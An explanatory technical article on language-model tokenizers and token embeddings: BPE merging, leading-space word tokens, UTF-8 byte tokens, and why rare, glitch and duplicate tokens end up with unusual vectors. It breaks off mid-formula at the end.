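# Why word-initial tokens, non-Latin scripts and byte tokens can look like outliers in a language model's embeddings

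## What is a token embedding, and what makes one look like an outlier?

A language model computes with numbers, so a program called the tokenizer first cuts text into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. An entry in the vocabulary can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a single byte. For each entry, the model stores a vector, a row of several hundred or several thousand numbers that training adjusts. This vector is the token's embedding, and the model uses it whenever the token appears.

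Researchers like to study these vectors because they are easy to extract and do not change with context. Most are similar in length and general position, but a few lie close to zero, certain groups sit apart from the rest, and some tokens have neighbours that make no obvious sense. Before interpreting these outliers, it helps to know how their tokens entered the vocabulary.

### Building a vocabulary by merging

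Most current models use byte-pair encoding, or BPE. Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a way to compress data, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text. The procedure first splits every word into single characters and adds a mark (here ·) for the end of the word. It then counts all pairs of adjacent symbols, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever that pair occurs, and adds the new symbol to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps until it reaches the number of merges the designer chose in advance.

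Sennrich and colleagues show this on a tiny text that contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Ten merges give the following.

| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |
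| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

Each merge changes the pair counts used to choose the next one. The pair w + e starts with eight occurrences, more than l + o, but six of them are in "newest", and the first merge turns those into w + es, leaving only two. When pairs tie, the program merges the one it found first.

The text has ten different letters and the end mark, so the vocabulary now holds 21 tokens. To split new text, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in order. The word "lowest", which is not in the text, becomes low + est·. This happens to be a sensible way to divide an English superlative, but the merges were chosen only by counting pairs, which also produced "wi". The vocabulary also keeps tokens from intermediate merges, such as "es", which no word in this text uses any more. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces many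 under-trained tokens (tokens the model rarely or never saw in training) to leftovers of this kind.

Real vocabularies are much larger. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares ten tokenizers with 32,000 to 200,000 entries each. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model whose tokenizer many later ones imitate, has 50,257 entries: 256 bytes, 50,000 tokens made by merging, and one marker for the end of a text.

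### The space before a word

Before applying BPE, tokenizers split text by a fixed rule into pretokens, and merges cannot cross the boundaries between them (*TokEval*, 2026). When Radford, Wu and colleagues built GPT-2's tokenizer, they noticed that unrestricted merging wasted vocabulary space on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?" (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). They therefore forbade merges between different kinds of character, but let a space join the word that follows it because this improved compression considerably. The splitting rule reconstructed from Anthropic's Claude tokenizer in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) still lets a word take a leading space.

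Most common words therefore have two entries. The sentence "the cat saw the dog" becomes "the", " cat", " saw", " the" and " dog", with different tokens for the first and second "the". *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (Land and Meister, 2026) gives the example of "to be or not to be", where cl100k, the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, uses different tokens for the two occurrences of "to". Capitalization adds more forms, so "the", "The" and "THE", each with and without a leading space, make six. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, cl100k stores 3,784 as single tokens. These words have 4.2 forms each on average, and 771 have all six.

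A *word-initial token* includes the space before a word in its text, so it can occur only where a word follows a space. A *mid-word token* doesn't include the space. The name is slightly misleading, because these tokens also appear at the start of a text and after a quotation mark or a bracket. Chinese, Japanese and Thai put no spaces between words, so the distinction rarely applies to them.

Since a space is invisible in print, vocabularies show it with a mark. Google's tokenizer library SentencePiece (Kudo and Richardson, 2018) writes it as ▁, so "Hello world." can become Hello, ▁wor, ld and a full stop. GPT-2's files write it as Ġ. Some older tools instead mark where a word continues, with @@ in the software of Sennrich and colleagues and ## in Google's BERT. Anyone comparing two vocabularies has to remove these marks first, or identical tokens will look different.

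### Characters, bytes and UTF-8

The odd choice of Ġ comes from the way computers store text. A file is a sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255, which programmers usually write as two hexadecimal digits from 00 to FF. Unicode gives every character a number called its code point, and UTF-8 is the usual way to turn code points into bytes. Code points below 128 take one byte of the form 0xxxxxxx. Larger ones take two bytes (110xxxxx 10xxxxxx), three (1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx) or four, and the binary digits of the code point fill the x positions.

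| Character | Code point | Its binary digits, as UTF-8 divides them | Bytes | As GPT-2's files print it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | U+0065 | 1100101 | 65 | e |
| é | U+00E9 | 00011 101001 | C3 A9 | Ã© |
| 語 | U+8A9E | 1000 101010 011110 | E8 AA 9E | èªŀ |

For é, the prefix 110 and the digits 00011 make 11000011, or C3, and the prefix 10 and the digits 101001 make 10101001, or A9. The Chinese character 語 ("language") is encoded the same way in three bytes. Bytes from 80 to FF, the *high bytes*, occur only in multi-byte characters. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) note in *UTF-8 Plumbing* that thirteen of them (C0, C1 and F5 to FF) never occur in valid UTF-8.

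People often misread the last column of the table because GPT-2's vocabulary files represent every byte with a printable character. Most printable bytes are shown as themselves, while the space and the control codes are shown as letters from further up the Unicode list. The space, for example, appears as Ġ. A string like èªŀ in a list of "strange" tokens may therefore be an ordinary Chinese character.

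BPE needs a starting set of symbols to merge. Radford and colleagues calculated that starting from Unicode characters would require more than 130,000 symbols before the first merge, against 256 for bytes. They chose bytes, and the method is now known as *byte-level BPE*. Under it, 語 begins as three tokens and becomes one only if it is frequent enough for merges to join them. Merges can also produce a token that covers only part of a character, or one that includes part of the next character. Firestone and colleagues show this with a Sanskrit phrase of nine code points, अग्निमीळे, which cl100k splits into twelve tokens. The first character, with bytes E0 A4 85, becomes one token for E0 A4 and another for 85. Later in the phrase, a single token holds one complete character and the first two bytes of the next. Tokens that include only part of some character's encoding are called *partial-character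 tokens*. When the same researchers tokenized a Serbian phrase in Cyrillic with the vocabulary of Qwen3 (a model family from Alibaba), the result contained no partial-character tokens.

The alternative is *byte fallback*. Every ordinary token must consist of whole characters, and the vocabulary also includes one token for each byte, used only for characters that have no token of their own. Google's Gemma 3 uses three byte tokens for ꙮ, a letter that occurs in a single fifteenth-century manuscript. Firestone and colleagues classify Qwen, Llama 3, OLMo and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 as using byte-level BPE, and Llama 1 and 2, Mistral and the first three generations of Gemma as using byte fallback.

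In a byte-level vocabulary, the token for byte 0x65 is the letter e. A fallback vocabulary has a separate entry for the letter, so its token for byte 0x65 is a duplicate that the tokenizer never produces from ordinary text. Land and Bartolo found many such duplicates in the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families.

### The embedding table and the output matrix

The *embedding table* is a matrix with one row per token. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) describes the token's number as a lookup key, which retrieves that token's row of trainable values. In the smallest GPT-2, the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, or about 38.6 million numbers. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) gives a total of 537 million for a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens and rows of 4,096 numbers.

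The lookup doesn't use a token's spelling. The rows for "the" and " the" start as random numbers, no more alike than any other two rows, and can become similar only through training.

A second matrix sits at the other end of the model. When the last layer has produced its final state, a vector *h*, the *output matrix* turns it into one score per token. The score of token *i* is the dot product of *h* with that token's row *w*ᵢ: multiply matching coordinates and add up the products. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

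p(i) = exp(*w*ᵢ · *h*) / Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ · *h*)

Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended using the same matrix for the input and output embeddings. Models that do this have *tied* weights, and the others are *untied*. Tying saves a larger share of the parameters in a small model than in a large one. According to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3 models are tied up to 4 billion parameters and untied from 8 billion. GPT-2 and Gemma are tied, while Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are untied.

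A tied model uses the same row to read a token and to predict it, and prediction seems to influence the row more. Lopardo and colleagues took a tied and an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and aligned their matrices with the best-fitting linear map. The tied rows then had an average cosine similarity (defined below) of 0.719 with the untied output rows, but only 0.525 with the untied input rows. The two versions had somewhat different training data, which makes the comparison less reliable, but a second pair of models gave the same ordering. An odd vector in a tied model may therefore reflect how the model predicts a token more than how it reads one.

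### Measuring vectors

The *norm* of a vector is its length, ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + x_d²). The *Euclidean distance* between two vectors is the length of their difference, ‖x − y‖. Their *cosine similarity*, x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), compares only their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The *centroid* of a table is the average of all its rows. A token's *nearest neighbour* is the other token closest to it, which can vary with the measure used.

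Suppose a model had five tokens and vectors of only two numbers, with "zq" as some rare fragment:

| Token | Vector | Norm | Distance from " cat" | Cosine with " cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " cat" | (4, 3) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| " dog" | (3, 4) | 5 | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| " run" | (−3, 4) | 5 | 7.07 | 0 |
| " walk" | (−4, 3) | 5 | 8 | −0.28 |
| "zq" | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

"zq" is an obvious outlier by norm, since its vector is a tenth as long as all the others, but its direction is ordinary and exactly the same as that of " cat". The nearest neighbour of " cat" is " dog" by Euclidean distance and "zq" by cosine similarity.

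Many researchers first subtract the centroid from every row so that a direction common to the whole table does not dominate the comparison. In the toy table the centroid is (0.08, 2.86). After subtraction, " cat" becomes (3.92, 0.14) and "zq" becomes (0.32, −2.56), and their cosine similarity drops from 1 to about 0.09, even though the tokens themselves haven't changed. This happens because subtracting the centroid from a very short vector leaves mostly the centroid with its sign reversed.

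How much this matters varies by model. Shravan measured the length of the centroid in six models and found that it was between 0.19 and 0.35 in four of them, 2.18 in SmolLM2-135M and 21.99 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The average cosine between rows is only 0.05 in GPT-OSS, against 0.45 in SmolLM2, which suggests that the GPT-OSS centroid is long because the rows are very long, not because they all point the same way.

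### Four senses of "outlier"

Writers on embeddings use "outlier" in at least four senses, and a token can be an outlier in one sense but not in the others.

The simplest kind of outlier is an embedding with an *unusual norm*. Land and Bartolo plotted the measures they use to find under-trained tokens, including input norms, and saw a second peak near zero in most models. Whether a norm is unusual depends on which tokens it is compared with, because norm also varies with frequency. In OLMo-1B, whose input and output embeddings are tied, Lopardo and colleagues found that the norm rises with a token's frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in their sample and then falls.

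Tokens can also form a *separate cluster*. Each vector has close neighbors, so none need look unusual on its own, but the group lies apart from the other tokens. A plot can show a distinct cluster without showing where the vectors lie. Land and Bartolo plot such a cluster of added tokens in Rakuten 7B, a model whose makers extended an existing vocabulary for Japanese, but the plot's axes are two measures of under-training.

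A token can also be an outlier in a third sense, by having *unusual neighbours*. For "run", the closest tokens in several of Shravan's models were forms such as "Run", " run" and ".run", while "runs", "runner" and "running" did not make the top five, so spelling variants are normal neighbours. A token stands out when its neighbours are unrelated strings, or when it is a *hub*, one of a small set of points that are nearest neighbours of very many others.

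The last is *unusual local dimension*. A token's local dimension is an estimate of how many independent directions the tokens around it vary in. If points are evenly spread, doubling the radius of a circle on a flat sheet takes in four times as many points, while doubling the radius of a ball in a solid block takes in eight times as many. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) uses this growth rate to look for places where the dimension changes abruptly. The GPT-2 tokens it flagged can appear only at the beginning of words.

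That finding raises the question, for all four senses, of where an oddity comes from. It may come from how the tokenizer split the text and how often each piece appeared in training, or from something the model learned about language, such as a word's grammar or its several meanings.

A difference between embeddings can reflect both the tokenizer and the language. If a tokenizer splits "readable" into "read" and "able", the mid-word token "able" occurs largely as a suffix, while " able" is an adjective. A model that gives them different vectors has learned something true about English, but it could do so only because the tokenizer had separated them. Causes are also hard to separate for scripts. Tokens in Hangul, the Korean script, occur almost entirely in Korean text, so a cluster of Hangul tokens might reflect the writing system, the language or the amount of Korean in the training data.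 A plot of the vectors would look much the same in each case.

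## How does training leave some tokens with unusual vectors?

Before training, every row of the embedding table and the output matrix holds small random numbers. Each training step then changes some rows more than others, depending on which tokens occur in the text. A token that almost never occurs can end up with an unusual vector in either matrix, but the reason is different for each matrix.

### One training step

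During training, the model reads a stretch of text and, at each position, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is −log p(t), where t is the token that actually comes next. For each number in the model, the training program computes a gradient, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose. An optimizer then moves the number a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

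In an untied model, an input row affects the loss only when its token is in the text, so the gradient is exactly zero for the rows of all other tokens. Many developers use *weight decay*, which multiplies the model's numbers by a factor slightly below one at each step. With a factor of 0.9999, a row that gets no gradient keeps 37% of its length after 10,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 100,000. Without weight decay, such a row keeps its random starting values.

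An output row, by contrast, gets a gradient at every position, because softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary. If *h* is the model's final state and η the step size, plain gradient descent changes row *i* by

Δ*w*ᵢ = η (yᵢ − pᵢ) *h*

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. In a vocabulary of four tokens, with " cat" as the correct one, a step might look like this:

| Token | Probability | Change in its output row |
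|---|---|---|
| " cat" | 0.70 | +0.30 η*h* |
| " dog" | 0.20 | −0.20 η*h* |
| " run" | 0.09 | −0.09 η*h* |
| "zq" | 0.01 | −0.01 η*h* |

The row for " cat" moves towards *h* and the other three move away from it. The rows for " dog" and " run" will move towards the final states at positions where those tokens are correct, but if "zq" never occurs in the training text, its row only ever moves away. All tokens that never occur move away from the same final states, so their rows come to point in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo suggest that this shared direction lets the model give all such tokens very low scores at once.

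Recent models show both effects. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of rows that no text can select. Some of these are padding rows, which exist because developers often round up the size of the table. Qwen3.8-27B has 243 padding rows, with a median input norm of 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens. In MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, the medians are 0.02 and 1.60. MiniCPM5-2B has no padding, but its vocabulary includes 478 reserved tokens. Their input rows are all exactly zero, and their output rows are all the same vector, with a norm of 0.385. Long training with weight decay could produce both results by erasing the random starting values, although the developers may also have overwritten these rows.

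In a tied model, each row receives both input and output updates, so the row of an unused token keeps changing. Lopardo and colleagues recorded the two gradients separately for the first 1,000 steps of training a tied OLMo-1B and found that about 70% of the total came from the output side. When they multiplied the input gradients by five, the table after 10,000 steps was slightly more similar to an untied input matrix (an average cosine of 0.222 instead of 0.216) and slightly less similar to an untied output matrix (0.369 instead of 0.384). These differences are small but consistent with the stronger gradient shaping the table. In a tied model, a row's direction is therefore a better clue than its length that the token is unused.

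### Why rare tokens crowd together

Researchers first noticed the shared push because it seemed to affect the whole vocabulary. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, studied a tied model that translated English into German. Almost all pairs of its word vectors had a positive cosine similarity, so the vectors lay in a narrow cone. Vectors from the older Word2Vec method spread out around the origin. Researchers call an uneven spread of directions *anisotropy*.

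Their explanation starts with a word that never occurs. If the rest of the model stays fixed, the word's output row *w* affects the loss at each position only through

log(exp(*h* · *w*) + C)

where C collects the terms of all other words. The loss falls whenever *h* · *w* falls. Now suppose that some direction *v* has a negative dot product with every final state. Moving *w* along *v* then lowers the loss at every position, however far *w* has already moved, so the best possible *w* is infinitely long. Gao and colleagues prove that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the final states (the smallest convex shape containing them all) leaves out the origin. They argue that layer normalization, a standard rescaling step in these models, makes this almost certain.

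Most text doesn't contain a given rare word, so training affects its row in nearly the same way as the row of a word that never appears. Any two rare words are both absent from most of the text, so the best positions for their rows are close together.

Weight decay and the end of training keep real rows finite. The argument still implies that an unused token's output row tends to grow, while its untied input row can only shrink or stay the same. The common idea that unused tokens have short vectors applies to input rows.

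Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested whether rare tokens also affect the others. They trained a small six-layer model on Wikipedia text and counted the least frequent 20% of the vocabulary as rare. In plots of early training, the rare tokens moved away from the rest first and the other groups followed. They then repeated the training with the rare rows frozen at their starting values. They measured isotropy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the vectors spread evenly in all directions. Freezing the rare rows raised the score from 0.29 to 0.74 for the whole table, and from 0.43 to 0.84 for the frequent tokens alone, whose rows still trained normally.

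To find the cause, they split the gradient of a rare token's row into a pull towards contexts where the token is correct, a push away from contexts where a common token is correct, and a push away from contexts where another rare token is correct. Blocking only the push from other rare tokens' contexts left the isotropy score at 0.32, close to the ordinary result. Blocking the push from common tokens' contexts raised isotropy and made perplexity on rare tokens, a measure of prediction error, roughly ten times lower than when that push remained active.

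In 2021, Biś, Podkorytov and Liu found that the vectors are spread almost evenly around their centroid, and that the cone appears mainly because the centroid has moved away from the origin. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) attributes this shift to Adam, the optimizer most developers use. The four changes in the table above add up to zero, as they do at every step, because the probabilities sum to one. The output gradients therefore cannot move the centroid under plain gradient descent. But Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, which makes all changes equally large on the first step. The four rows would move by +1, −1, −1 and −1 units instead of +0.30, −0.20, −0.09 and −0.01, and the sum would be −2. Adam continues to enlarge the small pushes on rare tokens throughout training, so the centroid drifts.

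Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this with a variant called Coupled Adam, which divides all embedding gradients by one shared estimate. In models of 125 to 760 million parameters, the centroid was 63% to 82% as long as the average row with ordinary Adam and at most 3% as long with Coupled Adam. In their largest runs, with 2.6 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens, Coupled Adam reduced the figure from 41% to 14%. They suspect that tying causes the remaining drift but did not test this.

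This kind of drift doesn't reflect anything about language. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) subtract the centroid from the output matrix after every step. This raises or lowers all scores by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities don't change. They do this because large scores cause rounding errors that can ruin a training run.

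How much a token's vector moves late in training also depends on the token's frequency. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tracked embeddings across saved versions of several models, leaving out the earliest phase of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. In two EuroBERT models, the correlation was about −0.2 and +0.1. The researchers think the result could be weaker there because EuroBERT learns to fill in masked words or because its developers balanced the languages in its training data.

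### Where unused tokens come from

A vocabulary can contain unused tokens even though BPE only merges pairs that occur often. Developers reserve some tokens for later use, as in MiniCPM5. Most of the others exist because developers build the tokenizer first, usually from a smaller and different collection of text than they use to train the model.

A string can be common in the tokenizer's data for reasons that have little to do with language. The tokenizer data for StarCoder2, a family of programming models, is public, so Land and Bartolo could trace several odd tokens to their source. Several very long tokens came from one file that repeated "Loremipsum"-style filler to show how long a Java variable name can be. The token "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for eastern Swiss German, came from a list of word game answers sorted by dialect.

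Other unused tokens are left over from merging, like "es" in the earlier example. GPT-2's vocabulary contains the username " TheNitromeFan" and the fragment " TheNitrome", which would appear only if someone wrote the name without "Fan". Ordinary words also leave fragments. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found "rastructure", left over from "Infrastructure", in the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B. When they deleted the merge that creates the fragment, the tokenizer could no longer build the full word and split it into three tokens.

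These leftovers became widely known in 2023, when Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins published a blog post about " SolidGoldMagikarp", one of a group of tokens that OpenAI's models could not reliably repeat and often gave unrelated answers to. People have since called such tokens *glitch tokens*. In 2024, Li and colleagues examined 182,517 tokens from seven models and looked for glitch tokens as dense clusters in a graph of embeddings, according to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026). Tang and colleagues cite user reports of similar behaviour in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

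Comparing models that share a tokenizer shows how much the mismatch in data matters. For each model, the table gives the number of under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed among the top 2% of candidates, using the method described below.

| Tokenizer | Model | Model's data compared with the tokenizer's | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | similar | 49 / 999 |
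| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | similar | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | more distant | 103 / 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | more distant | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | same | 10 / 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | same | 14 / 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | different | 178 / 993 |

The comparison is imperfect because the models also differ in size and only GPT-2 has tied embeddings. Even so, models in the GPT-NeoX group differ more than tenfold despite having the same vocabulary. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

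### How Land and Bartolo find under-trained tokens

Their method has three stages, and the first uses only the tokenizer. They decode each token to text and tokenize that text again. If the original token doesn't come back, they call it unreachable. They set aside unreachable tokens and partial-character tokens, since neither kind can be put into an ordinary prompt.

Next, they rank the remaining tokens with an indicator computed from the model's weights. For a tied model, they first choose a reference set R of tokens that they know to be unused, such as reserved tokens or padding rows, and average the output rows of that set:

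*u* = (1/|R|) Σ *w*ᵢ, summed over all *i* in R

They then compute the cosine distance of every token's row from this average, which is one minus the cosine similarity:

dᵢ = 1 − (*w*ᵢ · *u*) / (‖*w*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*‖)

A small distance suggests that the token has received the same training updates as the unused ones. For an untied model, the indicator is instead the norm of the token's input row, which needs no reference set. A small norm is suspicious.

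A shift in the average of all rows could make the rows look alike, so they also tried subtracting that average, or removing the direction in which the rows vary most, before computing the distance. Neither correction gave consistently better results. In GPT-2 Medium, all versions led to the same 49 confirmed tokens. In Gemma 2B, subtracting the average raised the count from 3,161 to 3,310, and removing the direction of greatest variation lowered it to 2,889.

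Finally, Land and Bartolo check the top 2% of the ranking by prompting the model. One prompt describes a device that repeats its input exactly and shows it repeating the token many times. Another is a conversation in which an assistant explains what a phrase means and begins by quoting it. A third just repeats the token. An ordinary token should be very easy to predict in all three. The model generates three tokens for each prompt, and they count the tested token as confirmed if its probability never reaches 1% for any prompt.

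Land and Bartolo could compare their indicators with actual training counts for OLMo v1.7 7B because its developers publish its data. The indicators tracked how often a token occurred across about ten orders of magnitude, from never to billions of times. Using prompts, they confirmed 175 of the 993 top candidates, compared with 191 when they tested all 49,575 suitable tokens. Testing 2% of the tokens therefore found about 92% of what the full test found. Most candidates were not confirmed, partly because a fixed 2% includes ordinary tokens in any model that has few bad ones. There were no false alarms among the very lowest scores.

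Across the models studied, the prompts typically confirmed between 5% and 50% of the candidates, or 0.1% to 1% of the whole vocabulary. Jamba, a model from AI21, had only 6 confirmed tokens out of 1,280 candidates. Qwen1.5 32B had 2,450 out of 2,966, about 1.6% of its vocabulary. That vocabulary adds many entries to OpenAI's cl100k.

The weights of closed models are not available, but researchers can still look for candidates using only the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo searched the published Claude 2 vocabulary for long tokens contained in even longer ones, and found examples such as "CandidateFaciNum" inside "iCandidateFaciNum". Claude 2.1 failed to copy some of these strings correctly. The Claude 3 models, which appear to use a new tokenizer, copied them correctly.

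### Newer applications

These results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, but researchers have since applied the same idea to newer ones. *MUTANT* (2025) uses it to compare two vocabularies for Indian languages, in tied models trained with the LLaMA-3.2-1B design. The vocabularies share their first 90%, but one fills the rest with ordinary BPE merges and the other with sequences of several words. The researchers added dummy tokens that never occur, averaged their vectors and looked for other tokens nearby. They found far fewer in the multi-word vocabulary. They report only closeness to the dummy tokens, so the nearby tokens are candidates rather than confirmed failures.

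Zhang and colleagues use vector norms to estimate how often particular byte tokens appeared in a model's training data, after calibrating the norms on ordinary tokens of known frequency.

Tang and colleagues tested models' behaviour instead of examining their weights. They asked ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of the tokens failed at least one test, compared with Land and Bartolo's 0.1% to 1%. This definition is much broader, however, since a model can know a word well and still miscount its letters. Only 15% to 29% of the failing tokens failed the counting test alone, so most failures involved repetition or spelling. The number of failures also depends on model size. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 22,026 tokens, while Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same vocabulary, failed on 15,878. Failing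 these tests is therefore weak evidence that a token was rare in training.

To repair each failing token, they searched for another sequence of tokens that spells exactly the same text and gave the model that sequence instead. On average, 85% of the failing tokens then passed all three tests, with no change to the model's weights. In those cases, the model could handle the text, and the problem was the single token used to represent it.

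### Short vectors that don't belong to rare tokens

The input norm indicates under-training only if unused rows end up shorter than used ones, which depends on choices that developers often don't document. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay on its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output rows instead. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, weight decay applies only to rows used in the current step, so unused rows don't approach zero, although a low norm still predicts under-training.

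A short vector doesn't mean that a token was unused, even in models where unused tokens have short vectors. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's experiments with ordinary Adam, frequent tokens tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, with correlations between norm and frequency from −0.41 to −0.66. With Coupled Adam, the correlations were between +0.69 and +0.87. The model designs and data were the same, so changing the optimizer was enough to reverse the relation. These models had tied embeddings, and the result may not carry over to untied input rows. But Zhang and colleagues measured four current models, three of them known to be untied or stored with separate matrices, and found that the norm rises with frequency only up to a point that differs from model to model.

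A token can also be common as an input but never one the model has to predict, such as the marker that opens a text. Land and Bartolo found that Jamba's marker had clearly been trained, yet the model gave it a probability of at most about 10⁻⁸ when prompted to repeat it. Its output behaviour looks like that of an unused token, and only the input side shows how often it occurs.

A group of vectors can also stand out because its tokens were very common in training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* reports clusters of ethically concerning vocabulary in the output matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B, along some of the directions in which the matrix varies most. The paper interprets this as a sign that these words, unlike glitch tokens, occurred often in training. This interpretation is based only on the weights, since Qwen's training data is not public.

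## Why does the same word get different vectors at the start of a word and elsewhere?

Tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so the same word can be split into entirely different tokens depending on whether a space comes before it. For example, " together" can be a single token, while "together" after a quotation mark becomes "to" and "gether". The model then looks up one row of the embedding matrix in the first case and two different rows in the second.

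Land and Meister found 5,178 words in cl100k that are one token in one form and several tokens, usually two, in the other. Many other words have a token for each form. With their capitalized forms, the 3,784 common English words mentioned earlier take up nearly 16,000 rows. Each row is trained only on its own token's occurrences, so the rarer form of a common word can get as little training as a rare word.

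Land and Meister trained tokenizers of about 35,000 entries on each of six languages. With the usual leading spaces, between 18% (Russian) and 39% (Korean) of the entries matched another entry except for a space. English was at about 25%. In *Lost in Space*, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) found similar shares in released models, where such pairs made up 22% to 32% of the tokens in the Phi, Llama and Qwen vocabularies and 40% in Gemma's.

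### How similar are the two vectors?

Hamilton and Mimno report that the two forms of a word have an average cosine similarity of 0.369 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.386 in the 70B model. Random pairs of tokens average 0.016 and 0.008 respectively, so the two forms are clearly related, but a similarity of 0.369 still means an angle of about 68 degrees. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives a higher similarity, about 0.6, between the two forms of each letter used to label multiple-choice answers in Llama 3.1.

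Unequal training could explain part of the difference. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, " culture" is token 7,829 and "culture" is token 70,905. Tokens in this kind of vocabulary are numbered roughly in the order they were merged, so the form with the space was probably much more common in the tokenizer's data. Hamilton and Mimno also tokenized 16 GB of online text and counted both forms in such pairs. Word-initial forms were 2.5 to 2.7 times as common as mid-word forms with the Llama, Gemma and Qwen tokenizers, and 1.66 times as common with Phi's. This average gap is probably too small to leave most of the mid-word forms under-trained, though individual pairs can be far more uneven.

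The two forms may also have different meanings. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) inspected 100 random pairs that differ only by a space. They compared the first place where each form occurred in their training text. In 53 pairs the meanings were very similar, as with " writing" and the end of "handwriting". About half of the others had clearly different meanings. For example, " he" is a pronoun, while "he" in "breathe" is the end of a verb. The remaining pairs were fragments too short to have an obvious meaning, such as "sche", which occurs in both "schemed" and "Nietzsche".

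### What do duplicate rows cost?

A model can learn that two rows stand for the same thing, but it needs data to do so. To measure how much, Schäfer and colleagues gave every token in a 16,000-token vocabulary a duplicate with the same meaning, and chose between the two at random each time the token occurred.

They then duplicated the whole vocabulary of a small GPT-2-style model and trained it on 1.2 billion tokens of text from books. It reached a perplexity of 22.7, compared with 21.9 for the same model without duplicates (lower is better). The model without duplicates reached 22.6 when trained on only 85% of the data, so the model with duplicates would need about 17% more data to make up the difference. With half the data, the model without duplicates reached only 25.3. The model with duplicates did much better than that, so much of what it learned about one copy of a token must have carried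 over to the other.

The two copies of a token started from unrelated random vectors but ended with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the similarity was higher for frequent tokens. They became similar because both copies occur in the same contexts and so receive similar gradients. After fine-tuning on a set of language tasks with only one copy of each token, the model was just as accurate when tested with the other copy.

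Real twins in these models had a similarity of only about 0.4. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of meaning, because the artificial copies were equally frequent, while real twins usually differ in frequency. A better test is to force the twins to share an embedding row and see whether the model gets worse.

Schäfer and colleagues did this for forms that differ by a space, by capitalization or by a plural "s". When scoring a model with separate embedding rows, they added up the probabilities of the forms that the other model merges, so that it was not penalized for having to choose between them. The table shows the average perplexity over four runs, which is comparable only within a row of the table.

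| Forms merged | Separate rows | Shared row | Shared row plus extra vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without a space | 21.80 | 22.14 | 21.92 |
| Upper and lower case | 21.50 | 21.87 | 21.45 |
| Singular and plural | 21.56 | 21.82 | 21.59 |
| All three | 20.99 | 22.08 | 21.15 |

Sharing a row made the model worse every time. For spaces, the loss was equivalent to removing between 5% and 10% of the training data. Information theory gives a reason. Let H(original) be the lowest possible loss when predicting the next merged token from the original context, and H(merged) the lowest possible loss when the context is merged too. Then

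H(merged) − H(original) = I

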